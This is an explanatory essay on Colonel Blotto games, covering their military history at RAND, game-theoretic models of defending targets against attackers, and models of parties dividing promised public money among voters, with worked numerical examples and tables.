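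Some of these games become manageable again if the players follow a common random signal. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws allocations for all the players together, and no player expects to gain by deciding beforehand to ignore the mediator. Pollatos and Kontogiannis cite learning algorithms that find approximate equilibria of this kind efficiently, even with several players and different values. But the players' choices are then correlated, unlike in a game where each player decides in secret.

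## Dividing an army among separate battlefields

Military analysts took up the game long before anyone could compute solutions to large versions of it. At RAND, Belzer, Dresher and Helmer-Hirschberg (1949), in *Local Defense of Targets of Equal Value*, studied how an attacker and a defender should act when each knows the other's capacity but not the other's plan. Tukey's abstract appeared the same year, and Gross and Wagner's memorandum in 1950. Dalkey (1964), also at RAND, explains in *Games and Simulations* that game theory appealed to analysts because it was the first model that seemed to suit a process in which the opponent controls some of the variables. It also offered a safe plan, since a commander who used it could only gain from the enemy's mistakes.

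### The post-war programme

Naval researchers worked on similar problems. Commanders often have to divide their forces among fronts before they know clearly how the enemy is deployed. *Some blotto games* (Blackett, 1954) starts from this problem and works out what each side should do in interdiction games, where one side tries to block the other's movements or supplies. *Pure strategy solutions of blotto games* (Blackett, 1958) shows that a fixed plan that sends some force to every battlefield can be optimal if the payoffs change smoothly with the forces sent. A proposed plan can be tested with little more than basic calculus, by checking that moving a little force from one battlefield to another does not help. This test showed that several solutions in the classified literature were wrong.

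Beale and Heselden (1962) had an initial strike in mind when they wrote *An approximate method of solving Blotto games*. Their definition of a Blotto game, quoted in Shubik and Weber's *Systems Defense Games*, allows any payoff rule on a battlefield as long as the payoff depends only on the two forces there and the total payoff is the sum across battlefields. Beale and Heselden made such games manageable by solving a smaller game about the average number of units sent to each battlefield.

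In *Optimal Tactics in a Multistrike Air Campaign* (1954), the RAND mathematician Dresher treated a campaign as a series of moves, with missions against the enemy's air force and against surface targets, and showed how the best tactics depend on the rate of losses. Colleagues ran a related game on an analogue computer and then on an IBM 701, trying many strategies for each side and picking out the good ones by inspection. Dresher's textbook *Games of Strategy* (1961) solved a simplified version exactly.

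By 1964 the enthusiasm had faded, and Dalkey gives two reasons. Games with interesting military content were too hard to solve, even with the most powerful computers. And outside tactical battles, war is usually not a game in which one side's loss is the other's gain.

Dalkey thought the pessimism was premature and proposed using simple games to find promising plans, which detailed simulations could then test. RAND was building three linked models of this kind for nuclear war planning. In a trial of the simplest model, a computer compared about 25,000 pairs of strategies in two minutes and discarded every strategy that another one matched or beat in all cases. At most six strategies remained on each side.

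Paarporn and Marden describe research as sparse for decades after this early interest, until Roberson's 2006 paper. Missile defence motivated some of the work that continued. In *New Fictitious Play Procedure for Solving Blotto Games* (2004), Lee, a captain in the South Korean air force, calls missile attack and defence the main application of Blotto games. Lee found approximate solutions by letting each side repeatedly choose the best reply to everything the other had played so far. The computer only has to count how often each side has sent each number of units to each area. Lee doubted that anyone could use such models directly on realistic problems, but hoped they would show what good plans look like.

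### Ten units against seven

A small example, solved with Gross and Wagner's rules for two hills, shows where the advice to commanders comes from. Suppose A has 10 units and B has 7, and the low hill is worth 1 point and the high hill 2. A's surplus of 3 units goes into 10 three times, so each side needs three plans. From each plan to the next, the number of units on the low hill rises by 3 for A and by 3.5 for B. Because the high hill is worth twice as much, each of A's plans is half as likely as the one before, while each of B's is twice as likely.

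The table shows the points A wins. The first number in each plan is the force on the low hill.

| | B plays (0, 7), chance 1/7 | B plays (3.5, 3.5), chance 2/7 | B plays (7, 0), chance 4/7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plays (2, 8), chance 4/7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A plays (5, 5), chance 2/7 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| A plays (8, 2), chance 1/7 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A averages 15/7 points, or about 2.14, whichever of B's plans meets A's mixture and whichever of A's plans meets B's mixture. Neither side can do better with any other plan, so B can expect 6/7 of a point.

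As in the earlier game with 6 units, B mostly attacks the less valuable hill, sending an average of 5 of its 7 units there. B must still attack the high hill sometimes, or A could safely move units away from it.

### Advice to a commander

The first piece of advice is to choose a plan partly at random. This helps the weaker side most, since B wins nothing with a plan that A can predict but 0.86 points on average with the mixture. A, the stronger side, can secure 2 points with a fixed plan, by keeping slightly more than 7 units on the high hill and giving up the low one, and the mixture raises that to an average of 2.14.

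A commander must also keep the chosen plan secret, but can reveal the odds used to draw it. Dalkey points out that announcing the odds does not lower the commander's average score, because all the enemy's plans in the table do equally well against those odds. If A knows which plan B has drawn, A takes both hills every time. If B knows A's draw, A's average falls to 11/7, about 1.57 points, which is worse than the best fixed plan. A commander who can't keep the draw secret should therefore not randomise.

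The Marine Corps Association's *On Intelligence Part I* illustrates the value of knowing how an enemy has divided its forces, using a game in which winning two of three battlefields is enough. An enemy who spreads 99 units as (33, 33, 33) loses to (0, 34, 34), which takes 68 units. An enemy who places 100 units as (70, 20, 10) loses to (0, 21, 11), which takes only 32.

The third piece of advice is that the weaker side should give up some positions to be strong elsewhere. In the two-hill game, B leaves one hill empty five times in seven. With many equal battlefields, B uses the "guerrilla warfare" strategy in Roberson's solution and chooses at random which battlefields to leave empty. The stronger side should instead use "complete coverage", holding every position in unpredictable strength.

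### Many small units or a few large ones

*Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* (Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue, 2021), a RAND study, uses the game to compare a mosaic force with a "monolithic" one, which has to allocate its strength in larger units. A mosaic force has many smaller platforms that commanders can combine as needed, instead of a few large ones that each do many things. The concept of mosaic warfare comes from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which funded the study.

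The team called the ability to divide a force finely "fractionation" and computed equilibria for forces of different sizes. A companion article, *The Benefits of Fractionation in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Lamb, Grana and O'Donoughue, 2021), describes three versions of the game. In the first, both sides have one type of resource and differ only in how finely they can divide it. In the second, platforms also fail at random. In the third, there are several types of capability, and the winner of a battlefield depends on the combination each side sends. In one of the article's cases, the finely divided force has 50 units and, in equilibrium, never sends more than 25 to one battlefield.

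With one type of resource, the mosaic force does better than the monolithic one, but its advantage shrinks as the forces grow. Suppose that, in a smaller game than RAND's, two sides have 6 units each and compete for three equal battlefields, but one side can only move its units in blocks of three. If the other side sends 4, 1 and 1 in random order, it wins at least 5/3 battlefields on average, because 4 units beat a block and 1 unit takes any battlefield without one. With 18 units each, the side with blocks can hold its opponent to an average of 1.6 battlefields. With 180 units each, it can hold its opponent to about 1.51, close to an even 1.5, because the blocks are small compared with the force.

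Random failures mainly reduce the expected size of the arriving force. When the total force is small, however, the mosaic force can tolerate a higher failure rate. If each platform fails one time in ten, a force on two platforms loses at least half its strength 19 per cent of the time, and a force on six platforms does so less than 2 per cent of the time, although both lose a tenth on average.

When there are several capabilities and the battlefields respond differently to them, the mosaic force keeps its advantage however large the forces are. Fractionation has a different meaning in this part of the study, where the more finely divided force has fewer capabilities on each platform. A platform that carries both sensors and missiles takes both to a battlefield that may need only one, and adding more such platforms doesn't remove the waste. This RAND result is useful to planners because real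 forces have many capabilities, and the simpler game suggests that a large military gains little from dividing its force more finely.

The results show what happens if both commanders play optimally under the game's rules, and Grana and colleagues list what those rules leave out. They recommend adding payoffs based on real targets and on "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. They also recommend including forces that mix large and small platforms, and distinguishing reusable equipment, such as sensors, from weapons that run out, such as missiles. The study therefore gives a general reason to prefer small units but can't show how many a military should buy.

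### Where real battles differ

In a real campaign, forces arrive over days or weeks. In *A Game Theory Analysis of Tactical Air War*, Berkovitz and Dresher (1959) let both sides divide their aircraft again at every strike. Counterair missions destroy enemy aircraft, air defence weakens the enemy's counterair missions, and only support for ground troops adds directly to a side's score. If destroying aircraft matters only for later strikes, both sides should send everything to support the troops on the last strike, and neither gains by hiding its plan. On earlier strikes, neither side sees the other's choice in advance, so a predictable commander is still at risk.

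Reserves weaken the advice more, because a commander who holds units back until the enemy has committed its own doesn't need to guess. In the two-hill game, A would win all 3 points by moving second. If B moved second, A would do best to hold the high hill openly and accept 2 points. Randomising is therefore useful for forces that a commander must commit without knowing the enemy's choice, but not for forces the enemy can watch and respond to, as often happens when protecting fixed targets.

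A second objection is that one extra soldier doesn't decide a battle. Shubik and Weber call the classic rule the crudest form of "superior forces" model, and note that statistics on major battles don't seem to show that the larger force wins. They suggest a more flexible rule, in which x defenders hold a position against y attackers with probability

γxᵐ / (γxᵐ + (1 − γ)yᵐ).

Here γ measures how easy the position is to defend, and m how much a difference in troop numbers matters. If γ is ½ and the defenders have twice as many troops, they hold with probability 2/3 when m is 1, 4/5 when m is 2 and 99.9 per cent when m is 10. When m is small enough and the targets' values simply add up, each side has a safe fixed plan, the same proportional division as under Duffy and Matros's lottery rule. The commander then doesn't need chance or secrecy and shouldn't abandon any position. The advice to use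 chance and secrecy and to abandon some positions holds only where numbers are close to decisive. Shubik and Weber say that how much numbers matter is an empirical question, which depends on the target, the size of the forces, doctrine and morale.

*Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (2025) adds tactics to the problem. Both sides first divide their soldiers in secret, then play a smaller game on each battlefield, with payoffs that depend on the numbers they sent there. For example, an attacker might choose between two roads while the defender decides which to block. With few troops the defender has to guess, but with enough it can block both. Extra soldiers therefore improve a commander's options without guaranteeing victory. If each battlefield's value changes only gradually with the numbers, a predictable division is less of a disadvantage.

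Commanders also rarely know the enemy's total strength, which the early RAND work took as known. In Roberson's solution for equal battlefields, the stronger side, A, uses the same strategy for every b above 2/n, so it only needs to know that B is weaker, but not extremely weak. B's strategy does depend on A's strength. Suppose B has 50 units on ten battlefields and plans for an enemy with 100. If A actually has 150 and responds optimally, B wins 1.25 battlefields on average instead of the 1.67 it could have secured. If B plans for 150 and A has only 100, B wins at least 2.22 instead of 2.5. The general advice still holds, but the weaker side needs good intelligence about the enemy's total, and in this example B loses more battlefields by underestimating it than by overestimating it.

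Troops also differ, and a unit that is strong on one battlefield may be weak on another. RAND's *Allocation of Two Types of Aircraft in Tactical Air War* extends Dresher's approach to bombers and fighters, which each side divides among counterair, air defence and ground support over several strikes. The third version of the mosaic game does the same for capabilities in general. Secrecy still matters, because an enemy who knows where the bombers are going can send the right aircraft to meet them. But being strong elsewhere now means sending the types of unit that work best there, as well as sending more units.

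The game fits worst where both sides can lose. Dalkey's example is nuclear war, in which each side can aim its weapons at the enemy's weapons or at targets such as cities. If a side must commit its whole force to one or the other, attacking cities is at least as good whatever the enemy does, and both sides are destroyed. Dalkey let each side split its force, and assumed that a side grows more reluctant to accept further damage as its losses approach a catastrophic level. In the symmetric case, each side then aims 37.5 per cent of its force at the other's weapons, and neither suffers catastrophic damage. Neither needs to randomise, because neither has a reason to change its plan even if it knows the other's. Dalkey warned that the assumed payoffs probably vastly oversimplified what nations want in a nuclear war.

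## Protecting targets against an attacker

A government that protects airports, bridges and power stations against terrorists has to commit guards and barriers to particular places, while the attacker only has to choose where to strike, often after looking at the defences. The two sides also have different aims, unlike two armies that want to win the same battlefields. The government may count a single successful attack as a failure, and the attacker may prefer a famous site whose loss would do the government little harm. Paarporn and Marden describe similar problems for the Coast Guard, power grid operators and rangers who protect wildlife from poachers. The battlefields in all these cases are targets, and the game changes because targets may depend on one another and the attacker may move second.

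### Targets that depend on one another

In the classic game, the battlefields a player wins are worth the sum of their separate values. Shubik and Weber instead gave a value to every set of targets that might survive an attack, so their model could represent a telephone network that keeps working after losing one exchange but fails after losing three. If a country had several doomsday devices and needed only one, every set with at least one survivor would have the same value.

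In one worked example, a missile defence has three sites. Any single site alone is worth nothing, sites 1 and 2 are worth 1, sites 1 and 3 are worth 2, sites 2 and 3 are worth 3, and all three are worth 4. The two sides have equal forces, each site survives an equal fight half the time, and small differences in force change the odds only slightly. The best plan for both sides is then to send 2/9 of the force to site 1, 3/9 to site 2 and 4/9 to site 3.

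These shares reflect how much each site adds, on average, to whatever else survives. Site 1 adds nothing if both other sites are lost, 1 if only site 2 survives, 2 if only site 3 survives, and 1 if both survive. These four cases are equally likely, so site 1 adds 1 on average. The same calculation gives 1.5 for site 2 and 2 for site 3, so the forces are divided in the ratio 1 : 1.5 : 2. Political scientists call this average the Banzhaf value and use it to measure a voter's power in a committee.

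Shubik and Weber also let the defender spend money on hardening a site, which raises its chance of surviving a fight between equal forces. The first money should go to site 3. Once that site's chance has risen from 50 to about 58 per cent, site 2 is an equally good investment. As the budget grows without limit, the three sites receive nearly equal amounts. These results require the odds of survival to change smoothly with the size of the forces.

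### One breach is enough

The congressional inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 observed that terrorists need to succeed only once. Game theorists call a system a weakest-link network if the defender must hold every target and the attacker needs to take only one. Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, solved the case where the side with more force at a target wins it. They also replaced the fixed budgets with a price of 1 per unit of force, so each side buys as much as it likes and keeps whatever it doesn't spend.

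Let the intact system be worth w_D to the defender and a breach be worth w_A to the attacker, with n targets and ties going to the defender. If w_D is at least n·w_A, the following strategies form an equilibrium:

- The attacker stays at home with probability 1 − n·w_A/w_D. Otherwise it picks one target at random and sends a force drawn uniformly between 0 and w_A.
- The defender draws a single amount uniformly between 0 and w_A and puts that same amount on every target.

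An attacker who sends x units to one target wins with probability x/w_A, so its expected gain equals what it spends. Sending a smaller force to a second target is a waste, because the defence is equally strong everywhere and the smaller force can win only if the larger one does. For the defender, one more unit on a target prevents a breach with probability 1/w_D, so its expected benefit is 1, the same as its cost. The defender has other equilibrium strategies, but in every equilibrium the attacker strikes at most one target.

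Suppose there are four targets, w_D is 100 and w_A is 10. The attacker holds back from attacking 60 per cent of the time and wins half of the attacks it makes, so the system fails with probability 0.2. The defender spends 20 on average and the attacker spends 2. The defender's expected payoff after this spending is 60, and it falls by 10 for each target added. With ten targets the payoff is zero and the attacker always attacks. When the number of targets n is more than ten, the defender protects nothing with probability 1 − w_D/(n·w_A), which is one half for 20 targets.

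Backups reduce the defender's exposure. If two targets can do the same job, the attacker has to destroy both, and the defender guards at most one of them, chosen at random. Under Kovenock and Roberson's formula, the pair counts as half a target, and a group of five such targets counts as a fifth of one. Giving one of the four targets a backup would leave the defender with 65 instead of 60, less the cost of building the backup. Kovenock and Roberson (2015) found the same pattern in networks that fail when they lose their connections. The attacker strikes one randomly chosen set of points, just large enough to disconnect the network.

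The prediction that the attacker strikes one target at random depends on the rule for winning a target. Clark and Konrad's *Asymmetric Conflict* (2007) uses the lottery rule, under which a small force always has some chance of winning. The attacker then spreads its force evenly over every target, and neither side randomises. With the same four targets, the attacker sends about 0.6 units to each and the defender about 6.2, and the defender holds the whole system 68 per cent of the time instead of 80. The defender's net gain is about 43, and it falls to zero once there are eleven targets. Clark and Konrad found that with enough targets the defender gains nothing, even if it has an advantage at each one.

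*The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2010) reports a laboratory experiment in which attackers hit a single random target more than 80 per cent of the time when the larger force at a target always won. Under the lottery rule they still did so almost 45 per cent of the time, although the theory predicts that they would attack every target.

### When the attacker looks first

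Kovenock and Roberson let both sides move at once because defenders of borders and computer networks can hide their resources or move them at random. Concrete barriers are harder to hide, and Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, studied a state that divides its resources among several sites before the attacker chooses one. The defender then has one optimal fixed plan instead of the complicated mixed strategies of the classic game. This plan makes the attacker's best option as poor as possible.

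In the University of Chicago's classroom exercise *Strategic Adjustment Activity* (2019), a defender spreads 100 units of protection over several targets. The attacker sees the allocation and picks one target. An attack on a target with x units succeeds with probability (100 − x)/100. The table applies these rules to three targets that the two sides value differently.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
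|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's gain from a success | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Defender's loss from a success | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Units of protection | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Attacker's average gain | 4 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Defender's average loss | 20 | 18 | 4 |

The defender starts with target 3, which is the most attractive to the attacker. After 33⅓ units, an attack there is worth 8 on average, the same as an attack on target 2. The defender then protects both targets, keeping the attacker's average gains from them equal, until the units run out and both gains have fallen to 4.8. The defender leaves target 1 unprotected, despite standing to lose 20 there, because the attacker gains more by attacking target 2 or 3.

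The defender's own losses don't affect the allocation, only how the tie is broken. Moving units from target 2 to target 3 would weaken target 2 and send the attacker there, and moving them the other way would send it to target 3. In Powell's equilibrium the attacker strikes whichever of its equally good targets hurts the defender least, here target 3, because the defender can always break the tie by moving a tiny fraction of a unit from target 3 to target 2.

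Protecting a target can therefore divert attacks to other targets as well as stop them. If target 3 received ten extra units and the defender's other allocations stayed the same, the attacker would switch to target 2 and the defender's average loss would rise from 4 to 18. In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) found that a defender sometimes prefers a site to be more vulnerable, even when it could reduce the risk there at no cost, and sometimes leaves a site undefended. They also found that defenders do better when they allocate resources centrally. A local manager who thinks only of one site has no reason to consider attacks diverted to others.

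Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, included measures that protect every target at once, such as border defence, intelligence and counterterrorist operations. In the example, a border force that stopped one attacker in ten would reduce the defender's loss as much as spending ten more units at the targets. With eleven equally attractive targets and the same 100 units, matching that border force would take another 100 units. The case for spending at the border grows stronger as the number of attractive targets increases.

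### Secrecy and disclosure

In the example, the defender gains nothing by hiding the allocation. Each unit of protection lowers the chance of success by the same amount, so only the average protection at each target matters to an attacker facing a secret random allocation. No set of averages holds the attacker's expected gain below 4.8. A poorly chosen random allocation is worse for the defender. If each target were equally likely to get all 100 units, the attacker would strike target 3 and expect to gain 8.

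Secrecy matters if protection can't be divided. Suppose the 100 units are a single patrol that stops any attack where it is. If the attacker can see the patrol, the defender's best option is to leave target 3 unguarded and lose 10 there. If the defender instead sends the patrol to target 2 with probability 0.4 and to target 3 with probability 0.6, and keeps only the outcome secret, its average loss goes back to 4. But where the first guards at a site do the most good and later ones add little, random variation raises the average risk, so a steady, visible allocation is better.

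Announcing the odds helps the defender because the two sides value the targets differently. An attacker that knew nothing about the allocation could not strike target 3 every time, because the defender would expect that and secretly move everything there. In the equilibrium with simultaneous moves, the defender's allocation is still 40 and 60, but the attacker strikes target 2 a quarter of the time and target 3 the rest, which raises the defender's average loss from 4 to 7.5. Showing the allocation steers the attacker to target 3, where the defender loses less. If one side's gain were exactly the other's loss, announcing the odds would neither help nor hurt, as Dalkey noted for armies.

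Disclosure is riskier when the defender knows something the attacker doesn't. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) examines a defender who knows which sites are weak. Extra guards make a weak site safer, but they also draw the attacker's attention to it. Where the larger force wins, visible commitments also give the other side a chance to exploit them. In *Reinforcement Strategies in General Lotto Games* (2023), one player can respond to the other's early investments before the final stage, which can significantly improve that player's results.

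### A further game at each target

An attacker who has picked a target may still have to choose among several entrances. *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games*, discussed in the previous section, models this choice as a smaller game on each battlefield. In its security version, only the defender allocates soldiers. The defender may care about its total result over all targets or only about the target where it does worst. The second case amounts to facing an attacker who picks one target and then a way to attack it.

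Whether an equilibrium exists depends on the version of the game. Players may draw their allocations at random if soldiers are indivisible. For divisible soldiers, the table covers only equilibria in which players fix their allocations and randomise only in the smaller games.

| Soldiers | Who allocates them | Total over all targets | Worst target only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Both sides | Always exists | May not exist |
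| Whole | Defender only | Always exists | Always exists |
| Divisible | Both sides | May not exist | May not exist |
| Divisible | Defender only | Exists if payoffs are proportional to soldiers | Exists if payoffs change without jumps |

The worst-target aim suits a defender who needs a fixed plan, because the plan only has to raise the lowest of several payoffs. The algorithm for this aim repeatedly finds the target where the defender is doing worst and shifts soldiers there, much as the defender in the three-target example evens out the attacker's gains. It converged quickly in a test with 10 divisible soldiers and three targets, each with a small game between a guard and an intruder. When both sides allocate whole soldiers and care about the total, large games are hard to solve. With 200 soldiers against 100 on 50 battlefields, a standard linear program had not finished after seven hours,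 while a method in which the two sides learn by playing against each other finished in under three.

### What defenders know about attackers

There is little evidence that agencies divide their budgets this way. The US Department of Homeland Security has paid for some of the research, but most of it calculates what a defender should do without comparing the result with what agencies spend. The clearest practical use is at Los Angeles International Airport. In 2007, police there began scheduling vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols with a program that draws them at random, using odds from a game against an attacker who watches. This is the patrol problem, in which the attacker knows the odds but not the draw, rather than a division of money among cities or power stations.

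The main criticism is that defenders have to guess what attackers want. In the three-target example, if a success at target 1 is worth 5 to the attacker instead of 4, the attacker strikes target 1, which has no protection, and the defender loses 20 instead of 4. Two units there would have prevented this. If the attacker values target 2 at 8.2 instead of 8, it strikes there, and the defender's average loss is 18. The allocation that is best in theory leaves the attacker exactly indifferent, which also makes it the most sensitive to small errors.

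Researchers have tried to build the uncertainty into the models. Wang and Bier (2012), in *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, used experts' partial rankings to infer how much terrorists care about different features of a target. In *A sequentially variant Blotto game with one-sided and incomplete information* (2024), the defender doesn't know how the attacker values two sites. If it defends both, the attacker is more likely to strike the one where the defender expects to lose less, so the defender can still partly steer the attacker. But the probabilities in such models are guesses too, and with so few attacks there is little data to check them against. Some critics go further and argue that terrorists choose almost at random from a nearly unlimited list of targets. If so, defenders can't steer them, and protecting one site among thousands is rarely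 worthwhile.

The attacker's resources are also uncertain. *Choosing what to protect when attacker resources and asset valuations are uncertain* (Hausken, 2014) treats both the resources and the valuations as random draws. Underestimating the attacker is especially harmful where the larger force wins. In the weakest-link example with four targets, the defender never puts more than 10 units on a target, because it believes a breach is worth 10 to the attacker. If a breach is really worth 25, the attacker can send slightly more than 10 units to any target and win every time. The defender then loses the whole system, along with the 20 units it spends on average on protection.

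## Promising money to voters

Parties compete for voters partly by promising public money that they will control only if they win. In this version of the game, each voter is a battlefield and backs whichever of two parties promises them more. Each party divides the same future budget among the voters, because the money belongs to the treasury and a party gains nothing by leaving some of it unpromised.

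If the next government will have €1,000 per voter to hand out, a party that promises everyone €1,000 loses badly to a rival that promises €1,250 to 80 per cent of voters and nothing to the rest. As in the first section, a rival can beat any published plan.

### A very large electorate

The best-known model of this contest comes from the economist Roger Myerson's *Incentives to Cultivate Favored Minorities Under Alternative Electoral Systems* (1993). Each candidate chooses a probability distribution of offers, and each voter's offer is drawn separately from it. Offers can't be negative, and they must average 1 unit per voter, here €1,000. This is the General Lotto game, in which the budget holds only on average. The difference hardly matters in a large electorate. If offers are uniform between €0 and €2,000, the average over a million voters typically misses €1,000 by less than a euro.

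With two candidates, the equilibrium is for each to draw promises from a uniform distribution between €0 and €2,000, as in the Lotto solution for equal budgets. Against an opponent who does this, each euro promised to a voter, up to €2,000, adds the same chance of winning that vote, so a candidate can't win more than half the votes on average.

Myerson's candidates want to win the election, but the game has the same unique equilibrium if they want as many votes as possible, as Boyer, Konrad and Roberson (2017) note in *Targeted Campaign Competition, Loyal Voters, and Supermajorities*. With so many voters, a distribution that wins more than half the votes on average will almost certainly win the election.

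The voters in the model are identical, but the candidates offer them very different amounts. Half are offered less than an equal share, and one in ten is offered more than €1,800. Myerson calls groups that receive such large offers "favored minorities".

### More candidates and other ways of voting

Myerson also compared voting rules. Under a rank-scoring rule, each voter gives 1 point to the candidate with the best offer, 0 to the one with the worst, and fixed scores in between to the others according to rank. Under plurality voting, each voter names one candidate, so only the best offer earns a point. Borda voting spaces the points evenly. Under negative voting, each voter names the worst candidate and every other candidate gets a point.

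Suppose an offer beats any one rival's offer with probability F. The voter ranks it in place j when K − j rivals offer less and j − 1 offer more, so it earns on average

R(F) = Σ sⱼ · [(K − 1) choose (j − 1)] · Fᴷ⁻ʲ · (1 − F)ʲ⁻¹

points, with the sum running over all places j from 1 to K. In a symmetric equilibrium, where all candidates use the same distribution, the points must rise in proportion to the money:

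R(F(x)) = Q*·x, where Q* = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K)/K.

Here x is the offer as a multiple of the average. The reasoning is the same as with two candidates. If every unit of money buys Q* points at most, no candidate can score more than the average, which is also Q*. The largest offer is 1/Q* times the average. For plurality voting, R(F) is Fᴷ⁻¹ and Q* is 1/K, so

F(x) = (x/K)^(1/(K − 1)) for x between 0 and K.

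The table shows what this means for five candidates who can each promise €1,000 per voter.

| | Largest offer | Average offer to the luckiest tenth | Average offer to the unluckier half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two candidates, any of these rules | €2,000 | €1,900 | €500 |
| Five, plurality voting | €5,000 | €4,095 | €63 |
| Five, Borda voting | €2,000 | €1,900 | €500 |
| Five, negative voting | €1,250 | €1,250 | €766 |

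In a five-candidate race under plurality voting, a candidate needs only a fifth of the votes to stay level with the others, and the second-best offer to a voter doesn't win that vote. Generous promises to a few voters therefore work better than modest promises to many. Under negative voting, candidates mainly try to avoid being any voter's worst choice.

Evenly spread promises have a drawback, however. Myerson's *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems* (1999) shows that the political scientist Gary Cox's threshold, Q*, also measures the largest block of voters whose preferred policy every candidate can ignore. With five candidates, that is 20 per cent of voters under plurality voting, 50 per cent under Borda voting and 80 per cent under negative voting, where all five could ignore the policy a clear majority prefers.

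The most unequal promises come from rules that guarantee representation to minorities in districts with several seats. If each voter has one vote and five seats are available, the theory predicts about six serious candidates, and the largest offer is then six times the average. Myerson cites evidence that Japan's old multi-seat districts followed this pattern, with one more serious candidate than seats.

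Competition between candidates also affects how much they spend on projects that benefit everyone. Suppose the government could instead spend the €1,000 per voter on a project worth €1,800 to each of them. In a two-candidate race, a candidate who promised the project would lose to a rival who promised €1,900 each to 52 per cent of voters. In Myerson's model, all the candidates can settle on the project only if it is worth more than 1/Q* times its cost, which is twice the cost with two candidates and five times with five candidates under plurality voting. *The Drawbacks of Electoral Competition* (Lizzeri, 2000) similarly found that policies become less efficient as the number of candidates rises, because narrow benefits crowd out broad ones.

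### How unequal the promises are

*Distributive politics and electoral competition* (Laslier and Picard, 2002) studies two parties that each divide the same fixed sum among identical voters. Each party must now meet its budget exactly, so this is the equal-budget Blotto game with one battlefield per voter. Each offer is again uniform between zero and twice the average. A party can meet its budget by pairing voters at random and making the two offers in each pair add up to €2,000, twice the average.

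Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and close to 1 when one person in a large population gets everything. It equals half the average gap between two randomly chosen people, divided by the average amount. For uniform offers between €0 and €2,000, the average gap is €667, so the coefficient is

(667/2)/1,000 = 1/3.

Another way to get there is to line the voters up from the smallest offer to the largest. The first fraction p of them get offers from €0 up to 2,000p, or 1,000p on average, and so receive p² of the money. The unluckier half, for example, get a quarter. The Gini coefficient is one minus twice the area under this curve:

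1 − 2∫p² dp = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

Laslier and Picard describe the divisions that parties propose as "not far from the egalitarian one", though whether a Gini coefficient of one third is close to equality is a matter of taste. Household incomes after tax are about as unequal in many rich countries, but the one third applies only to the money the parties hand out. If every voter already has €30,000, adding an average of €1,000 in this way gives total income a Gini coefficient of about 0.01.

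When the budget holds exactly, the inequality of a platform depends on how the promises to different voters are coupled. With the pairing method and a large electorate, it is almost always close to 1/3. With Gross and Wagner's polygon, it ranges from 0 to 0.41 across draws and averages 0.32. A party that wants only votes has no reason to prefer the more equal method.

The same calculation extends to Myerson's larger fields. Under plurality voting with K candidates, the unluckiest fraction p of voters get pᴷ of the money, so the Gini coefficient is

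(K − 1)/(K + 1).

Under plurality voting, the Gini coefficient of the candidates' promises to voters is 1/2 with three candidates and 2/3 with five. With K candidates, it is 1/(K + 1) under negative voting. Under Borda voting it is 1/3 for any number of candidates.

These figures describe what candidates promise, not what the government pays. Under plurality voting the winner carries out its own platform, so the outcome is as unequal as the promises. If two parties share power equally and each voter gets the average of their two offers, some of the luck cancels out, and the Gini coefficient falls to 7/30, or about 0.23. Giertz compares the two systems in Myerson's model in *Distributive consequences of plurality voting versus proportional representation*. Candidates campaign in the same way under both, but for any given number of parties the outcome is more unequal under plurality voting.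 However, plurality voting tends to leave only two serious parties, and a proportional system with more than five produces a slightly more unequal outcome than a two-party plurality system.

### Votes or victory

Maximising votes and winning the election become different aims when voters fall into a few large groups. Laslier compared the two aims for three groups of unequal size in *Party Objectives in the "Divide a Dollar" Electoral Competition* (2005). Suppose the groups hold 45, 35 and 20 per cent of the voters, and a party must make the same offer to everyone in a group. A party that maximises its votes treats the groups as battlefields worth 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. Its average spending on each group is proportional to the group's size, or €1,000 per head in all three.

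A party that only wants to win treats the three groups as equal battlefields, because any two of them make a majority. On average it spends a third of its money on each group, so members of the largest group can expect €741 each, members of the middle group €952 and members of the smallest group €1,667. Members of a small group can expect more each, as long as the other groups need its votes.

Seeking votes and seeking to win also lead to different strategies, even with a huge electorate, if candidates have to fund their own campaigns. Boyer and colleagues let two equal candidates choose how much campaign effort to buy and how to spread it over individual voters. Candidates who want votes choose a fixed total and split the vote exactly in half. Candidates who want to win vary their totals at random, so one of them nearly always outspends the other and wins by more than a bare majority. In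 Myerson's game neither candidate can outspend the other, because both have the same public budget.

### When voters lean towards a party

Voters often prefer one party before they hear any promises. The model can include this by having every voter discount the other party's money. Suppose each euro from party B counts as 80 cents because voters trust or like A more. The game is then the General Lotto game with b = 0.8. A still makes offers uniformly between €0 and €2,000. B, the less popular party, offers nothing to a fifth of the voters and makes larger offers to the rest, uniformly between €0 and €2,500. B wins 40 per cent of the votes, and the Gini coefficient of its promises is 0.47.

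Sahuguet and Persico's *Campaign Spending Regulation in a Model of Redistributive Politics* (2006) connects contests of this kind with the all-pay auction, a connection that also solves the case in which each party has its own supporters. Suppose half the voters lean to A and half to B, and each voter values a euro from the other party at 80 cents. Each party still makes its own supporters offers spread uniformly between €0 and €2,000. It offers nothing to a fifth of the other party's supporters and up to €2,500 to the rest. A's average offer is €1,000 in both groups, but A wins 60 per cent of its own supporters and 40 per cent of B's. The Gini coefficient of each platform rises from 0.33 to 0.41.

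Kovenock and Roberson call this "poaching" in *Electoral Poaching and Party Identification* (2008), which allows many degrees of voter loyalty. In their model, a party offers nothing to a larger share of its opponent's voters when the opponent has stronger support, and inequality rises as the electorate becomes more polarised.

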